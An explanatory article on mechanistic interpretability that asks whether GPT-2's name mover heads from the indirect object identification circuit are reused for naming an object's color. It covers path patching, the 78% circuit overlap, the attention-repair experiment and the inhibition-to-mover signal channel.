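# Are the Heads That Copy Names in Indirect Object Identification General Components? Reuse Across Tasks, Model Sizes and Training

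## What is a mover head, and what would count as reusing it?

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next token. Layers of attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. MLPs, small feed-forward networks between these layers, process each position separately. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what each of these parts does.

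Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, correctly completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the last step, a few heads copy the name from earlier in the text into the prediction. The researchers called these name mover heads. "Mover head" is a wider term for any head that attends from the last position to an earlier token and raises the score of that token, or of something stored there, as the next word.

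Name mover heads could be specialists in names or general copying components, since the experiment gave them only names to copy. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argue in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that this matters because, if a model handles every task in a different way, explaining it task by task leaves researchers no better off than having the raw model.

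### Where a head attends and what it writes

At each position in the text, the model keeps a running vector, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Every head and every MLP takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into logits. A head in layer 7 can therefore influence a head in layer 9 by adding something to the stream that the later head's input matrices pick up.

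A head has two parts. The query-key part sets where the head attends. It computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position up to and including that one, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and turns the results into attention weights that sum to 1. The value-output part sets what the head writes. It is a single matrix, the product $W_O W_V$, which converts the residual stream at an attended position into a vector to add at the current one. Leaving out layer normalisation (a rescaling step), the output at position $t$ is

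$$h(x)_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$ and $A_{t,s}$ is the attention weight from $t$ to $s$.

Suppose a head at the end of the example sentence puts weight 0.6 on "Mary", 0.1 on each "John" and 0.2 on everything else. It writes 0.6 times its "Mary" vector and 0.2 times its "John" vector. If each vector raises the logit of its own name equally strongly, the head raises Mary's logit three times as much as John's.

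Training fixes both matrices, but the attention weights vary with the prompt because the query depends on what earlier heads have written to the current position. So a mover head could copy a name in one prompt and a color in the next with no change to its weights. For this to happen, something earlier in the model must direct the head's attention to the color, and the head's value-output matrix must copy color words as well as it copies names. An experiment can confirm one of these conditions without establishing the other.

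### The circuit on one sentence

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Four positions have short names: IO is the indirect object ("Mary"), S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the repeated subject ("John"), and END is the last token of the prompt ("to").

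The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. If Mary gets 16 and John gets 13, the logit difference is 3, and the model gives Mary about 20 times John's probability ($e^3 \approx 20$). A negative value means that John has the higher score. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A head that raised both names equally would leave the logit difference unchanged, so it measures the effect of the parts of the model that choose between the names but doesn't measure the effect of those that make a name likely in the first place.

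The researchers found a circuit (a small set of components that accounts for most of the behaviour) of 26 heads. It begins at S2, where duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads detect the repetition in two steps. First, a previous-token head writes at "and" that the token before it was "John". An induction head at S2 then matches on that information and attends to "and". Either way, the residual stream at S2 then encodes that "John" is a repeat and where the first "John" is.

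Inhibition heads (S-inhibition heads in the original work) then bring this information to END. They attend from "to" back to the second "John", and their output enters the mover heads' queries and turns the movers' attention away from John. This signal encodes both which token and which position to avoid, and the position part has more effect. Swapping in inhibition outputs with both parts reversed lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, and the movers copied John instead.

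Normally, that leaves Mary. The three main movers are heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counting from zero). They attend from END to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59 and write in the direction of its logit.

Backup mover heads do little of this copying in the intact model but much more when researchers ablate the main movers (remove their contribution). Negative mover heads also attend to names, but lower the score of the name they attend to. Ablating all three main movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, as if the backups had switched on to compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a different explanation. In the intact model, seven of the ten circuit heads in the layers after 9.6 and 9.9 already push against those two movers, in proportion to the movers' signal, so ablating the movers just removes this opposition.

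The circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside it is knocked out. But this account covers only attention heads. GPT-2 small also fails the task if all its MLPs after the first layer are removed, and their contribution remains largely unexplained.

Two of the kinds of head below play no part in this circuit and come from work on other tasks.

| Kind of head | What it does | Heads in GPT-2 small |
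|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Attends to the token just before the current one and writes information about it | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Duplicate-token head | Attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token | 0.1, 3.0 |
| Induction head | Attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token | 5.5, 6.9 |
| Inhibition head | Steers mover heads away from certain tokens or positions | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
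| Content gatherer head | Brings information about what the prompt asks for to the last position | None in the IOI circuit |
| Name mover head | Copies a name from earlier in the text into the prediction on IOI | 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 |
| Backup mover head | Copies mainly after an ablation of the main movers | Eight heads, among them 10.10 and 10.6 |
| Negative mover head (also: copy suppression head) | Lowers the score of the token it attends to | 10.7, 11.10 |
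| Argument mover head | Copies a function's argument name in a Python docstring | None in the IOI circuit |

### How researchers identify a mover

Ablating a head outright shows that it matters, but not how. Its output might go straight to the logits, or it might change the behaviour of some later head that does the real work. Path patching separates these routes. It needs a sender (say, head 9.9), a receiver (say, the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits), the original prompt and an altered one. For the altered prompt Wang and colleagues kept the template and filled it with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing singles out an answer. The method then takes four forward passes, each of them one run of the model from input to logits:

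1. Run the altered prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run the original prompt again with every head held at its value from pass 2, except the sender, which gets its value from pass 1. The MLPs recompute as usual. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt one last time with the recorded value inserted at the receiver, and let everything after it compute normally. Compare the logit difference with that of an untouched run.

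Holding the other heads fixed in pass 3 isolates the direct route, since the change at the sender can no longer travel through them. Suppose, for illustration, that the logit difference is 3.5 without patching and 2.8 with it. The direct route from that head then carried 0.7, a fifth of the total. If the patched value were 4.2 instead, the head had been favouring the wrong name. In the experiment, patching 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 caused large drops in the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 caused large rises. The researchers then worked backwards. They found the inhibition heads by using the movers' queries as the receiver, and the duplicate-token and induction heads by using the inhibition heads' values as the receiver.

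The size of a patching effect depends on the altered prompt. Merullo and colleagues' example changes only the second mention of the subject, so that the other name becomes the right answer. A patched mover then pushes towards that name instead of an unrelated one, so the same head should show a bigger drop. When experiments alter the prompt differently, comparing their rankings of heads is safer than comparing raw effect sizes.

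Path patching also leaves open what a head is doing on its route. To show that the three heads copy, Wang and colleagues checked that the more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed towards that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). They also computed a copy score, which tests the value-output part in isolation:

1. Take the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP.
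2. Multiply it by the head's value-output matrix. This gives what the head would write if it attended to that name and nothing else.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Check whether the name is among the top five.

The copy score is the share of names that pass, out of 1,000 samples. All three movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative movers, the researchers flipped the sign of the matrix and got 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

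Ranking in the top five of some 50,000 tokens is a strict test, and the gap is large. But the score assumes that the head attends to the name, so a head could pass without ever doing so when it matters. The score also covers only names, so it doesn't show whether the same matrix would copy "blue". Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) remarked in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that nobody had yet characterised what name movers do across ordinary text, which is one reason to doubt the label.

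### Same head, same role, same algorithm

The claim that a model reuses part of the IOI circuit could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The narrowest claim is that the same head serves two tasks. To support it, researchers need to run path patching on both tasks in the same model and find that the same head is important in each. They also need to check the head's attention and output on each task separately, because a head can belong to two circuits and do different things in them. Induction heads, for example, were first known for continuing a repeated pattern by raising the score of "B" after "A B … A". In the IOI circuit, their output acts as a pointer to the first mention of the subject. Merullo and colleagues make a same-head claim when they report a 78% overlap, in the larger GPT-2 medium, between the heads for IOI and those for naming an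 object's color.

A claim about role is looser because it requires only that some head does the same job. The evidence has to include a test of function that any head could pass or fail, plus a causal check. Tigges and colleagues applied such a rule to Pythia, a suite of models that comes with checkpoints (copies saved during training). They counted a head as a name mover only if it scored above 10% on a copying test and ablating it lowered the logit difference. The causal check excludes heads that copy well but play no part in the task, and the copying test excludes inhibition heads.

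A role defined on one task may also be too narrow. Researchers named head 10.7 a "negative name mover" because of its behaviour on IOI. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) then studied it on ordinary web text and found that it lowers the score of almost any token that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared in the text. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on that text and is not specific to names. The positive movers may not turn out the same way. Evidence of a general role is stronger when, as in this case, researchers can describe the mechanism without mentioning the task and test it on text that was not written for the task.

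The broadest claim is that models reuse the same algorithm, in which they detect the repetition, steer attention away from it and copy what remains. Evidence for this has to concern the links between steps, for instance how much of the effect on the movers' queries comes from inhibition heads rather than other heads upstream. Different parts can carry out the same algorithm, so only the claims about identity and role are claims about heads. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares six models on IOI, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, without matching up their heads. It looks for compact "cores" in the activations at S2 and END. In five of the models, removing one core left much of the ability to tell the names apart, with scores from 0.72 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Removing both left at most 0.55. That is decent evidence that the models share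 a structure, and it would stand even if a different mix of heads and MLPs wrote the cores in each model.

Whether two tasks use the same algorithm also depends on how broadly we describe the algorithm. "Use a repetition to decide what to copy" fits more tasks than "use a repetition to decide what not to copy", and with a broad enough description, many tasks would count as using the same algorithm.

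Identity has the opposite limitation, because it makes sense only within one model. The heads in a layer run in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so reordering the heads along with their weights would not change the model's behaviour. The second 9 in "9.9" is therefore an arbitrary label, and another model's head 9.9 is no more the counterpart of this one than that model's head 9.4 is.

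A second training run may also divide the work among a different number of heads, in which case the two runs' heads can't all be matched one to one. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined ten runs of Pythia-160m that differ only in their random seed and all reached 91 to 99% accuracy on IOI. To find how many heads it takes to carry the answer, they replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last token with those from a prompt where the other name is right. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model's answer switched on more than 90% of prompts. One head was enough in two of the runs, four runs needed exactly two heads, and three runs needed exactly three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads.

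Checkpoints from a single training run are an intermediate case. They are technically different models, but training changes the weights step by step and never reorders the heads, so it is reasonable to follow a head by its number and check whether its function stays the same.

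## Does GPT-2 use the same heads to name an object's color?

If the heads that copy names in IOI are general copying components, some of them should also matter in a task that has nothing to do with names. Merullo and colleagues (ICLR 2024) ran the first direct test of this by comparing the IOI circuit with the one GPT-2 uses to name an object's color.

GPT-2 small does badly on the color task, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads (384 in total, compared with 144 in the small model). Head numbers don't carry over between models, so they first had to find the IOI circuit again in the larger model.

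### The colored-objects task

The task is a simplified version of one in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt contains one worked example and then a question. In one prompt, the worked example lists an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, followed by a question about the textbook's color and the answer "Orange". The prompt then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with "What color is the pencil?" and "A:", so the correct next word is "Blue".

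The researchers generated 1,000 such prompts from 17 types of household object and eight colors. Objects and colors never repeat within a list, but they can appear in both the worked example and the second list. Every prompt has the same number of tokens. For path patching, the researchers paired each prompt with a version that asks about a different object on the same list. For instance, changing only "pencil" to "lighter" in the question makes "Yellow" the right answer.

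GPT-2 medium answered 49.6% of the prompts correctly. Its prediction was always one of the three colors on the second list, so random guessing among them would score about 33%. A model that solved a quarter of the prompts and guessed on the rest would also score about 50%. On IOI, GPT-2 medium gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on all 1,000 prompts.

The worked example is enough to make the model name a color from the list. Heads that do only this don't show up in the circuit, because they leave the logit difference unchanged.

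### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium

Merullo and colleagues followed the path patching procedure of Wang and colleagues as closely as they could and found all the same kinds of head. The movers include 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. The inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 affect the movers' queries most (the paper gives the last one as 13.14 in two places). Duplicate-token and induction heads affect the inhibition heads' values most. So the sequence of detecting the repetition, inhibiting and copying recurs in a second model, in different heads.

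GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium differ most clearly in their negative movers. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the score of the right name. GPT-2 medium has one active negative mover, 19.1, which attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the subject's score, which increases the logit difference. Path patching ranks 19.1 as the most important head for that difference. The heads that most affect its queries (16.0, 18.2 and 18.9) are mostly different from those that affect the movers' queries. The researchers suggest that a larger model may be able to keep the two signals separate, but they did not test this.

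### Tracing the color circuit backwards

On the color task, path patching to the logits again identifies a large set of movers. Head 15.14 accounts for 28% of the logit difference and 16.15 for 13%, by far the two largest shares. Heads 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 also contribute significantly. All five are also movers in the IOI circuit, but their ranking is different there, and 18.5 matters much more on IOI than on colors.

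The researchers also found that these heads attend from the last position to the color words on the second list. The more a head attends to a color word, the further its output points in the direction of that word's embedding (the vector that encodes the word). GPT-2 uses the same vectors to score its predictions, so this raises the logit of the attended color. The heads do the same with names on IOI. They therefore meet both conditions for reuse, since they attend to the color and their value-output matrices copy color words as well as names.

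Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, also tested whether heads copy names, using only the model's weights. They multiplied each token's embedding by a head's value-output matrix and then by the unembedding. They classed a head as name-copying if, for at least 15% of names, the token it promotes most is the name itself. All the GPT-2 medium movers passed, whether researchers had identified them on IOI or on colored objects. So even the heads that path patching selected on colors can copy names. The 15% threshold is fairly lenient, although the name must rank first among some 50,000 tokens.

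These heads don't copy every word equally well. Head 19.15 is oversensitive to "brown" and, to a lesser extent, "orange". It attends to "brown" and promotes it even when "brown" is a wrong option or appears in the worked example. This caused a large share of the model's errors.

The circuits differ in the step before the mover heads. In the color task, heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 affect the movers' queries most, and 13.3 has a smaller effect. These heads attend from the last position to the question, mainly to the object's name and the word "color". Merullo and colleagues call them content gatherer heads, a term from earlier work on how DeepMind's Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions.

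If the movers get all their information about which object the question names from the content gatherers, then cutting off that information should reduce accuracy to chance, or one in three. The researchers tested this by blocking the content gatherers' attention from the last position to the object in the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, which removes about nine tenths of the model's margin over guessing. Blocking attention in random heads instead left accuracy at 49.9%, so disturbing a few heads doesn't by itself explain the fall. Setting the content gatherers' output to zero had about the same effect as blocking their attention.

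Blocking these heads' attention to the word "color" did not lower accuracy. The word may still matter, because other parts of the prompt, including the worked example, also indicate that the answer should be a color.

The block also made the top five movers attend less to the right color and more to the wrong ones, but only when the right color was first or third on the list, not when it was second. This fits with the model's general sensitivity to the order of the options, which is itself a source of error.

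One step further back, the heads that most affect the content gatherers' values are duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3. They attend from "pencil" in the question to "pencil" on the list, or to the token just after it. The researchers confirmed these labels by running the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the heads showed the expected attention patterns. Many of these heads also detect the repeated name in IOI. These results show the route by which the repetition influences the movers, but they don't explain how the movers get from the position of "pencil" to the color, which is one word earlier.

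| Step | IOI in GPT-2 medium | Colored objects in GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads, at the second mention of the subject | Largely the same heads, among them 6.4 and 9.3, at the object named in the question |
| Steer the movers | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 | Content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 |
| Copy the answer | Movers, among them 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 | The same movers, with a different ranking |
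| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover 19.1 | No head with a large effect |

### Where to look and where not to look

In both tasks, the model has to choose among a few words in the prompt, and a repeated word determines which one is right. In IOI the repeated word is the wrong answer, so the inhibition heads steer the movers away from it. In colored objects the repeated word is the object whose color is the answer, so the content gatherers steer the movers towards the color word next to it.

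Merullo and colleagues consider the two processes very similar algorithmically. One could also call them two algorithms that share a first and a last step. The evidence that the same heads carry out those two steps is the same under either description.

The inhibition heads are still active on the color task. They attend to the three colors on the second list and to the answer in the worked example. These are reasonable places for an inhibition signal, since two of the three colors are wrong and repeating the previous answer is usually wrong too. But the heads spread their attention over all three colors and do not favor the wrong ones. If the resulting signal lowers the movers' attention scores for "blue", "black" and "yellow" by the same amount, it does not help them choose between the three. In practice the signal is slightly harmful, since the logit difference improved by about 1 to 3%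 when the researchers patched the route from these heads to the movers' queries.

In IOI, the repeated name marks the word to avoid. In the color prompts, the only relevant repetition is of the object, which points to the right color, so nothing marks the wrong ones. To inhibit only "black" and "yellow", the inhibition heads would first need the information that the question is about the pencil. Merullo and colleagues speculate that this information is not fully formed by the time the model reaches those heads. The layer numbers partly support this. Inhibition head 12.3 can't use the output of content gatherer 12.15, because both are in layer 12. But the other two inhibition heads are in layer 13, after all three of the main content gatherers, so the explanation works for them only if the signal needs more processing before they can use it.

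The inhibition heads' signal need not be about names, which is another reason to think they lack the right input and not the ability to help. In GPT-2 small, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, replaced the output of inhibition head 8.10 with vectors along a single line. Moving one way along the line made mover 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. If the inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium also signal positions, the same signal could in principle exclude colors. Forcing these heads to attend to the wrong colors does raise accuracy on the color task considerably.

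The negative mover 19.1 also seems to keep its function on colors while losing nearly all of its effect, contributing only about 1% of the logit difference. It puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which is often a sign that a head is doing nothing, and typically less than 5% on the color words. It still lowers the logits of the tokens it does attend to. So a head can drop out of a circuit because of where it attends, even when what it writes has not changed.

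### How 25 of 32 heads becomes 78%

To compare the circuits, the researchers took the top 2% of heads at each path patching step, which they judged to be the smallest cutoff that included the important heads for both tasks. This gave 25 heads that belong to both circuits. Four belong only to the IOI circuit: the three inhibition heads and the negative mover. Three belong only to the color circuit, and these are the main content gatherers. The overlap is the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads in either circuit, a measure known as the Jaccard overlap:

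$$\frac{25}{25 + 4 + 3} = \frac{25}{32} \approx 78\%$$

By this count, the IOI circuit has 29 heads and the color circuit has 28. The shared heads make up 86% of the first and 89% of the second, so the overlap would sound larger if the researchers had reported it as a share of one circuit. But a single percentage doesn't show how uneven the overlap is. It comes mainly from the heads that detect the repetition and the heads that copy, while the heads identified as steering the movers are entirely different in the two circuits.

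The figure also depends on which heads count as part of a circuit, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no well-defined criterion for this. Adding 13.3, the weaker content gatherer, only to the color circuit would give 25/33, or 76%. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used the color circuit in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* to test whether AI agents can work out what heads do. Their version has 27 heads: 11 movers, 7 content gatherers and 9 duplicate-token or induction heads. The total is close to 28, but it includes more than twice as many content gatherers.

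Haklay and colleagues also tested how well the heads in the color circuit are grouped. They swapped the query-key or value-output weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, reasoning that heads with the same function should be nearly interchangeable. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1, where a high score means that heads are much closer to others in their own group than to those in the nearest other group. The published grouping of the color circuit scored 0.02, compared with −0.28 for random groups and 0.21 for the published IOI grouping in GPT-2 small. So the labels "mover", "content gatherer" and "duplicate-token or induction head" do better than chance, but on this measure two heads with the same label may differ about as much as two heads with different labels.

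Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs can overlap heavily even when the tasks are unrelated. Even an overlap that holds at every reasonable cutoff would therefore need to be compared with the overlap between other pairs of tasks. The stronger evidence for reuse here is that particular heads, such as 15.14 and 16.15, copy the attended word in both tasks.

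### How the researchers chose the task

Merullo and colleagues explain in an appendix why they chose the color task. They were already studying it for other work and understood it well. They then noticed that it requires choosing the right answer from a list that also contains wrong ones, which resembled what the IOI circuit does.

They had not traced a full circuit for any other task when they prepared the study. They had taken a preliminary look at two tasks without this resemblance, predicting a number greater than a given one and naming a country's capital, and reported "virtually no overlap" with the IOI circuit. In the same paper's fuller analysis of those tasks, the overlap is roughly 17 to 25%, which is far below 78% but more than "virtually no overlap" suggests.

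The researchers chose a task that looked similar, so the 78% figure comes from a favorable case and can't be used to estimate how much two arbitrary tasks share or how often GPT-2 uses its movers. It is still good evidence that reuse happens, because the model could have followed a similar strategy but copied names with one set of late heads and colors with another. In GPT-2 XL, the two tasks share none of their ten most important heads.

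The choice of task also limits the kind of generality the result supports. Names and colors are different kinds of word, and repetition plays opposite roles in the two tasks. But in both, the answer is a single token that already appears in the prompt alongside a few similar alternatives. The result therefore supports a general role for the heads in copying one of several options from the text. The researchers say they can't confirm the circuit's generality beyond the tasks they studied.

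## Do the mover heads respond to the same control signal in both tasks?

Two tasks can share a mover head without sharing a mechanism, because different heads may control it. In GPT-2 medium, inhibition heads control the movers on IOI, but content gatherers control them on colored objects, where the inhibition heads slightly hurt performance. So the overlap between the circuits doesn't show whether the movers would still respond to the inhibition heads when the options are colors.

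The mover heads might respond to the same signal in both tasks if the weights connect the inhibition heads to them in a way that works for any list of options. But the connection could also depend on something specific to the IOI sentences. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) makes this plausible, since its results on Llama 3 models suggest that heads may have no fixed role and that a head's function depends on what the other heads are doing. The inhibition heads never send a useful signal on the color task, so researchers have to supply it and check whether the mover heads respond as they do on IOI.

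### The repair experiment

Merullo and colleagues intervened on the four heads that matter on IOI but don't help on colors: inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13, and negative mover 19.1. At the last position of each prompt, they overrode these heads' attention and split it equally between the two wrong colors. When the question is about the blue pencil, for example, each head puts a weight of 0.5 on "black" and 0.5 on "yellow". The intervention changes where the heads attend but not the matrices that determine what they write.

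| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colors | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 504 |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% | 219 |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% | 185 |
| All four | 93.7% | 63 |

Changing all four heads caused no new mistakes, so the whole gain came from correcting old ones. The two partial interventions remove 285 and 319 errors on their own, a total of 604. There were only 504 errors to begin with, so at least 100 prompts must be fixed by either one alone.

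The researchers then examined the movers on only the 496 prompts that the model had answered correctly from the start, so that switches from wrong to right answers couldn't cause the difference. The movers' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, while attention to the right color rose by 2.7 points. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, with especially large increases for 16.15 and 19.15.

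The gains also tended to be larger in heads that had mattered more before. With the four altered heads excluded, the Spearman correlation between a head's original path patching effect on the logits and the change in its contribution was 0.69. A value of 1 would mean that the two measures rank the heads in exactly the same order.

### Which results bear on the mechanism?

The rise in accuracy is the most striking result, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism. The intervention required the researchers to know which two of the three colors were wrong, which is enough to identify the right one. The 93.7% accuracy therefore doesn't measure what GPT-2 medium can do by itself.

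Some of the gain also comes from outside the mover heads. Head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to "black" and "yellow" would help even if no other head changed. Inhibition head 12.3 also directly lowers the logits of the words it attends to on both tasks, although Merullo and colleagues judge this effect too small to explain the improvement.

The change in the movers' attention is much better evidence. The researchers measured it with all four heads altered, but 19.1 can't have caused it, because the main movers are in layers 14 to 19 and a head in layer 19 can't affect attention in its own layer or an earlier one. That leaves the three inhibition heads as the source. The change also fits inhibition, because the movers' attention to the wrong colors fell more than their attention to the right one rose. A signal that pointed to the answer would more naturally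 have its larger effect on the right color.

The correlation of 0.69 is weaker evidence. Heads with a large direct effect on the logits can change more, so some correlation would be likely however the signal reached them.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that if the inhibition heads attend to the wrong colors, the mover heads attend less to those colors. This is good evidence that the connection isn't specific to names, but not that GPT-2 medium uses it when solving the color task normally.

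Merullo and colleagues tested random heads when they blocked the content gatherers, but they report no such control for the repair, so we don't know what would happen if three other heads in layers 12 and 13 attended to the wrong colors. On IOI, the inhibition heads also read a name that earlier heads have marked as a repeat, whereas in the repair they are forced to read the color words directly, and these need not be repeats. The movers could be responding to the identity of the colors, to their positions or to both.

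The model may also never reach an even split between two words on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention push a model's internal states outside their natural range. This is often harmless, but they also built small examples in which the unnatural state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and the model gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

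*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) looked for such cases by holding later MLP neurons within the range they show on ordinary prompts and measuring how much of the model's decision disappeared. Among 2,174 successful interventions on IOI in unmodified GPT-2 small, at most 0.3% of any standard type relied heavily on out-of-range activity. This is mildly reassuring for the repair, but the test doesn't cover pathways through attention, and it almost always misses unnatural combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range. Liu and Chen also didn't test forced attention patterns.

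Taking the signal from the model itself avoids the problem of supplying the answer. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, ran Llama-70B on a prompt to find the fruit in a list and saved the queries of certain middle-layer heads. They inserted these queries into a prompt to find the vehicle in a different list, and the model picked out the fruit there instead. With heads selected on object categories, the transfer worked for 86% of prompts about objects and 84% of prompts about people's professions, but only 4% of prompts about rhyming words. It also worked poorly when the question came before the list, because the model then tends to mark matching items as it processes them.

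These results show that one set of heads can respond to a signal that transfers across many lists. But the signal specifies what to select, so it is closer to what the content gatherers do than to inhibition. There is no comparable result for the repair, which did not transfer a signal from an IOI prompt to a color prompt.

### Why doesn't the model send the signal itself?

Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about the object comes too late for the inhibition heads to use. If so, this bottleneck could be one reason larger models do better on complex tasks. A deeper model might finish computing the information before its inhibition heads run, or have more inhibition heads in later layers. A recurrent model, which passes its state through the same layers repeatedly, might use the inhibition heads on a second pass.

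All this is speculation. The repair shows that the inhibition heads can help when they attend to the right places, as the explanation requires, but not that timing is what stops them. A more direct test would be to insert the completed information before layer 12 and see whether the heads then pick out the wrong colors without the repair.

### The channel from inhibition heads to movers

If the movers respond to inhibition whatever the options are, the signal should have a form that doesn't depend on names. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues looked for it in the weights of GPT-2 small. They started from a score that measures how strongly a later matrix reads what an earlier one writes. With vectors written as rows, it is

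$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

where $W_1$ is the value-output matrix of an inhibition head, $W_2$ is the query-key matrix of a mover and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For whole heads the score was mostly noise, and pairs known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

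The researchers then split each value-output matrix into 64 components by singular value decomposition:

$$W_1 = \sum_{i} s_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component reads along one direction, $u_i$, and writes along another, $v_i$. Its output is always a multiple of $v_i$, so it can carry only a single number. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads stood out once the heads were split into these components. One component of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's components in its connection to mover 9.9, and each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component.

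To check that these components matter when the model runs, the researchers deleted them one at a time and measured head 9.9's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. Deleting a single component generally reduced this gap by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. Keeping only the best-connected component of each inhibition head and deleting the other 63 preserved nearly half of the gap, which fell from 0.7 to about 0.3. Keeping each head's largest component instead left a gap of only 0.04.

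The components also affect the answer. Swapping the signal between prompts that call for opposite names removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average and reversed the model's preference in 35% of cases. The corresponding figures for a vector that other researchers had optimized for this purpose were 111.5% and 45.1%. Directions taken from the weights therefore come close to the optimized result, which is useful because optimization can find directions that work through a normally dormant pathway.

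Several later studies of GPT-2 small found the same connection by other methods. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also uses only the weights, and reports high scores from inhibition head 8.10 to mover 9.6 and to backup movers 10.1 and 10.6. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traces influences backwards from the name movers. It found an inhibition head upstream in all 100 cases, at a median rank of 4, while induction heads appeared in 84% of cases, at a median rank of 14. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes the weights and finds evidence that 8.6 writes a name-suppressing signal that enters the attention of 9.6. Together these studies are strong evidence that the channel exists, but they test it on indirect object identification, the task where researchers first found it.

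Some evidence from ordinary text suggests that the inhibition heads are used more widely. Merullo and colleagues found that, on web pages, these heads are most active in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. After a comma, for example, they attend to earlier items in the list.

The head with the strongest connection to the mover head 9.9 is 8.3, which is neither a mover nor an inhibition head. It attends to earlier words that would fit next. After "I am reading the", it gave an earlier mention of "book" about 35% of its attention, compared with about 5% for nouns that don't fit the verb. Amplifying its signal raised 9.9's attention to the chosen word from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent. Head 8.3 may therefore also steer the mover towards likely words, although the evidence is much weaker than for inhibition.

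### Recalling the missing item from a list

Merullo and colleagues next tested the channel on the Laundry List task, which has more than two options. Each prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. If the first sentence lists a pencil, a cup and a bowl and the second mentions the bowl and then the pencil, the answer is "cup". As in IOI, the repeated items are the wrong answers. The researchers made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

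GPT-2 small is biased towards the last item on the list, and its accuracy falls as the list grows. The inhibition heads attend to the repeated objects, but varying a single component mostly switched mover 9.9 between the first and last objects, skipping those in between. A single number is enough to choose between two names but apparently not among many objects.

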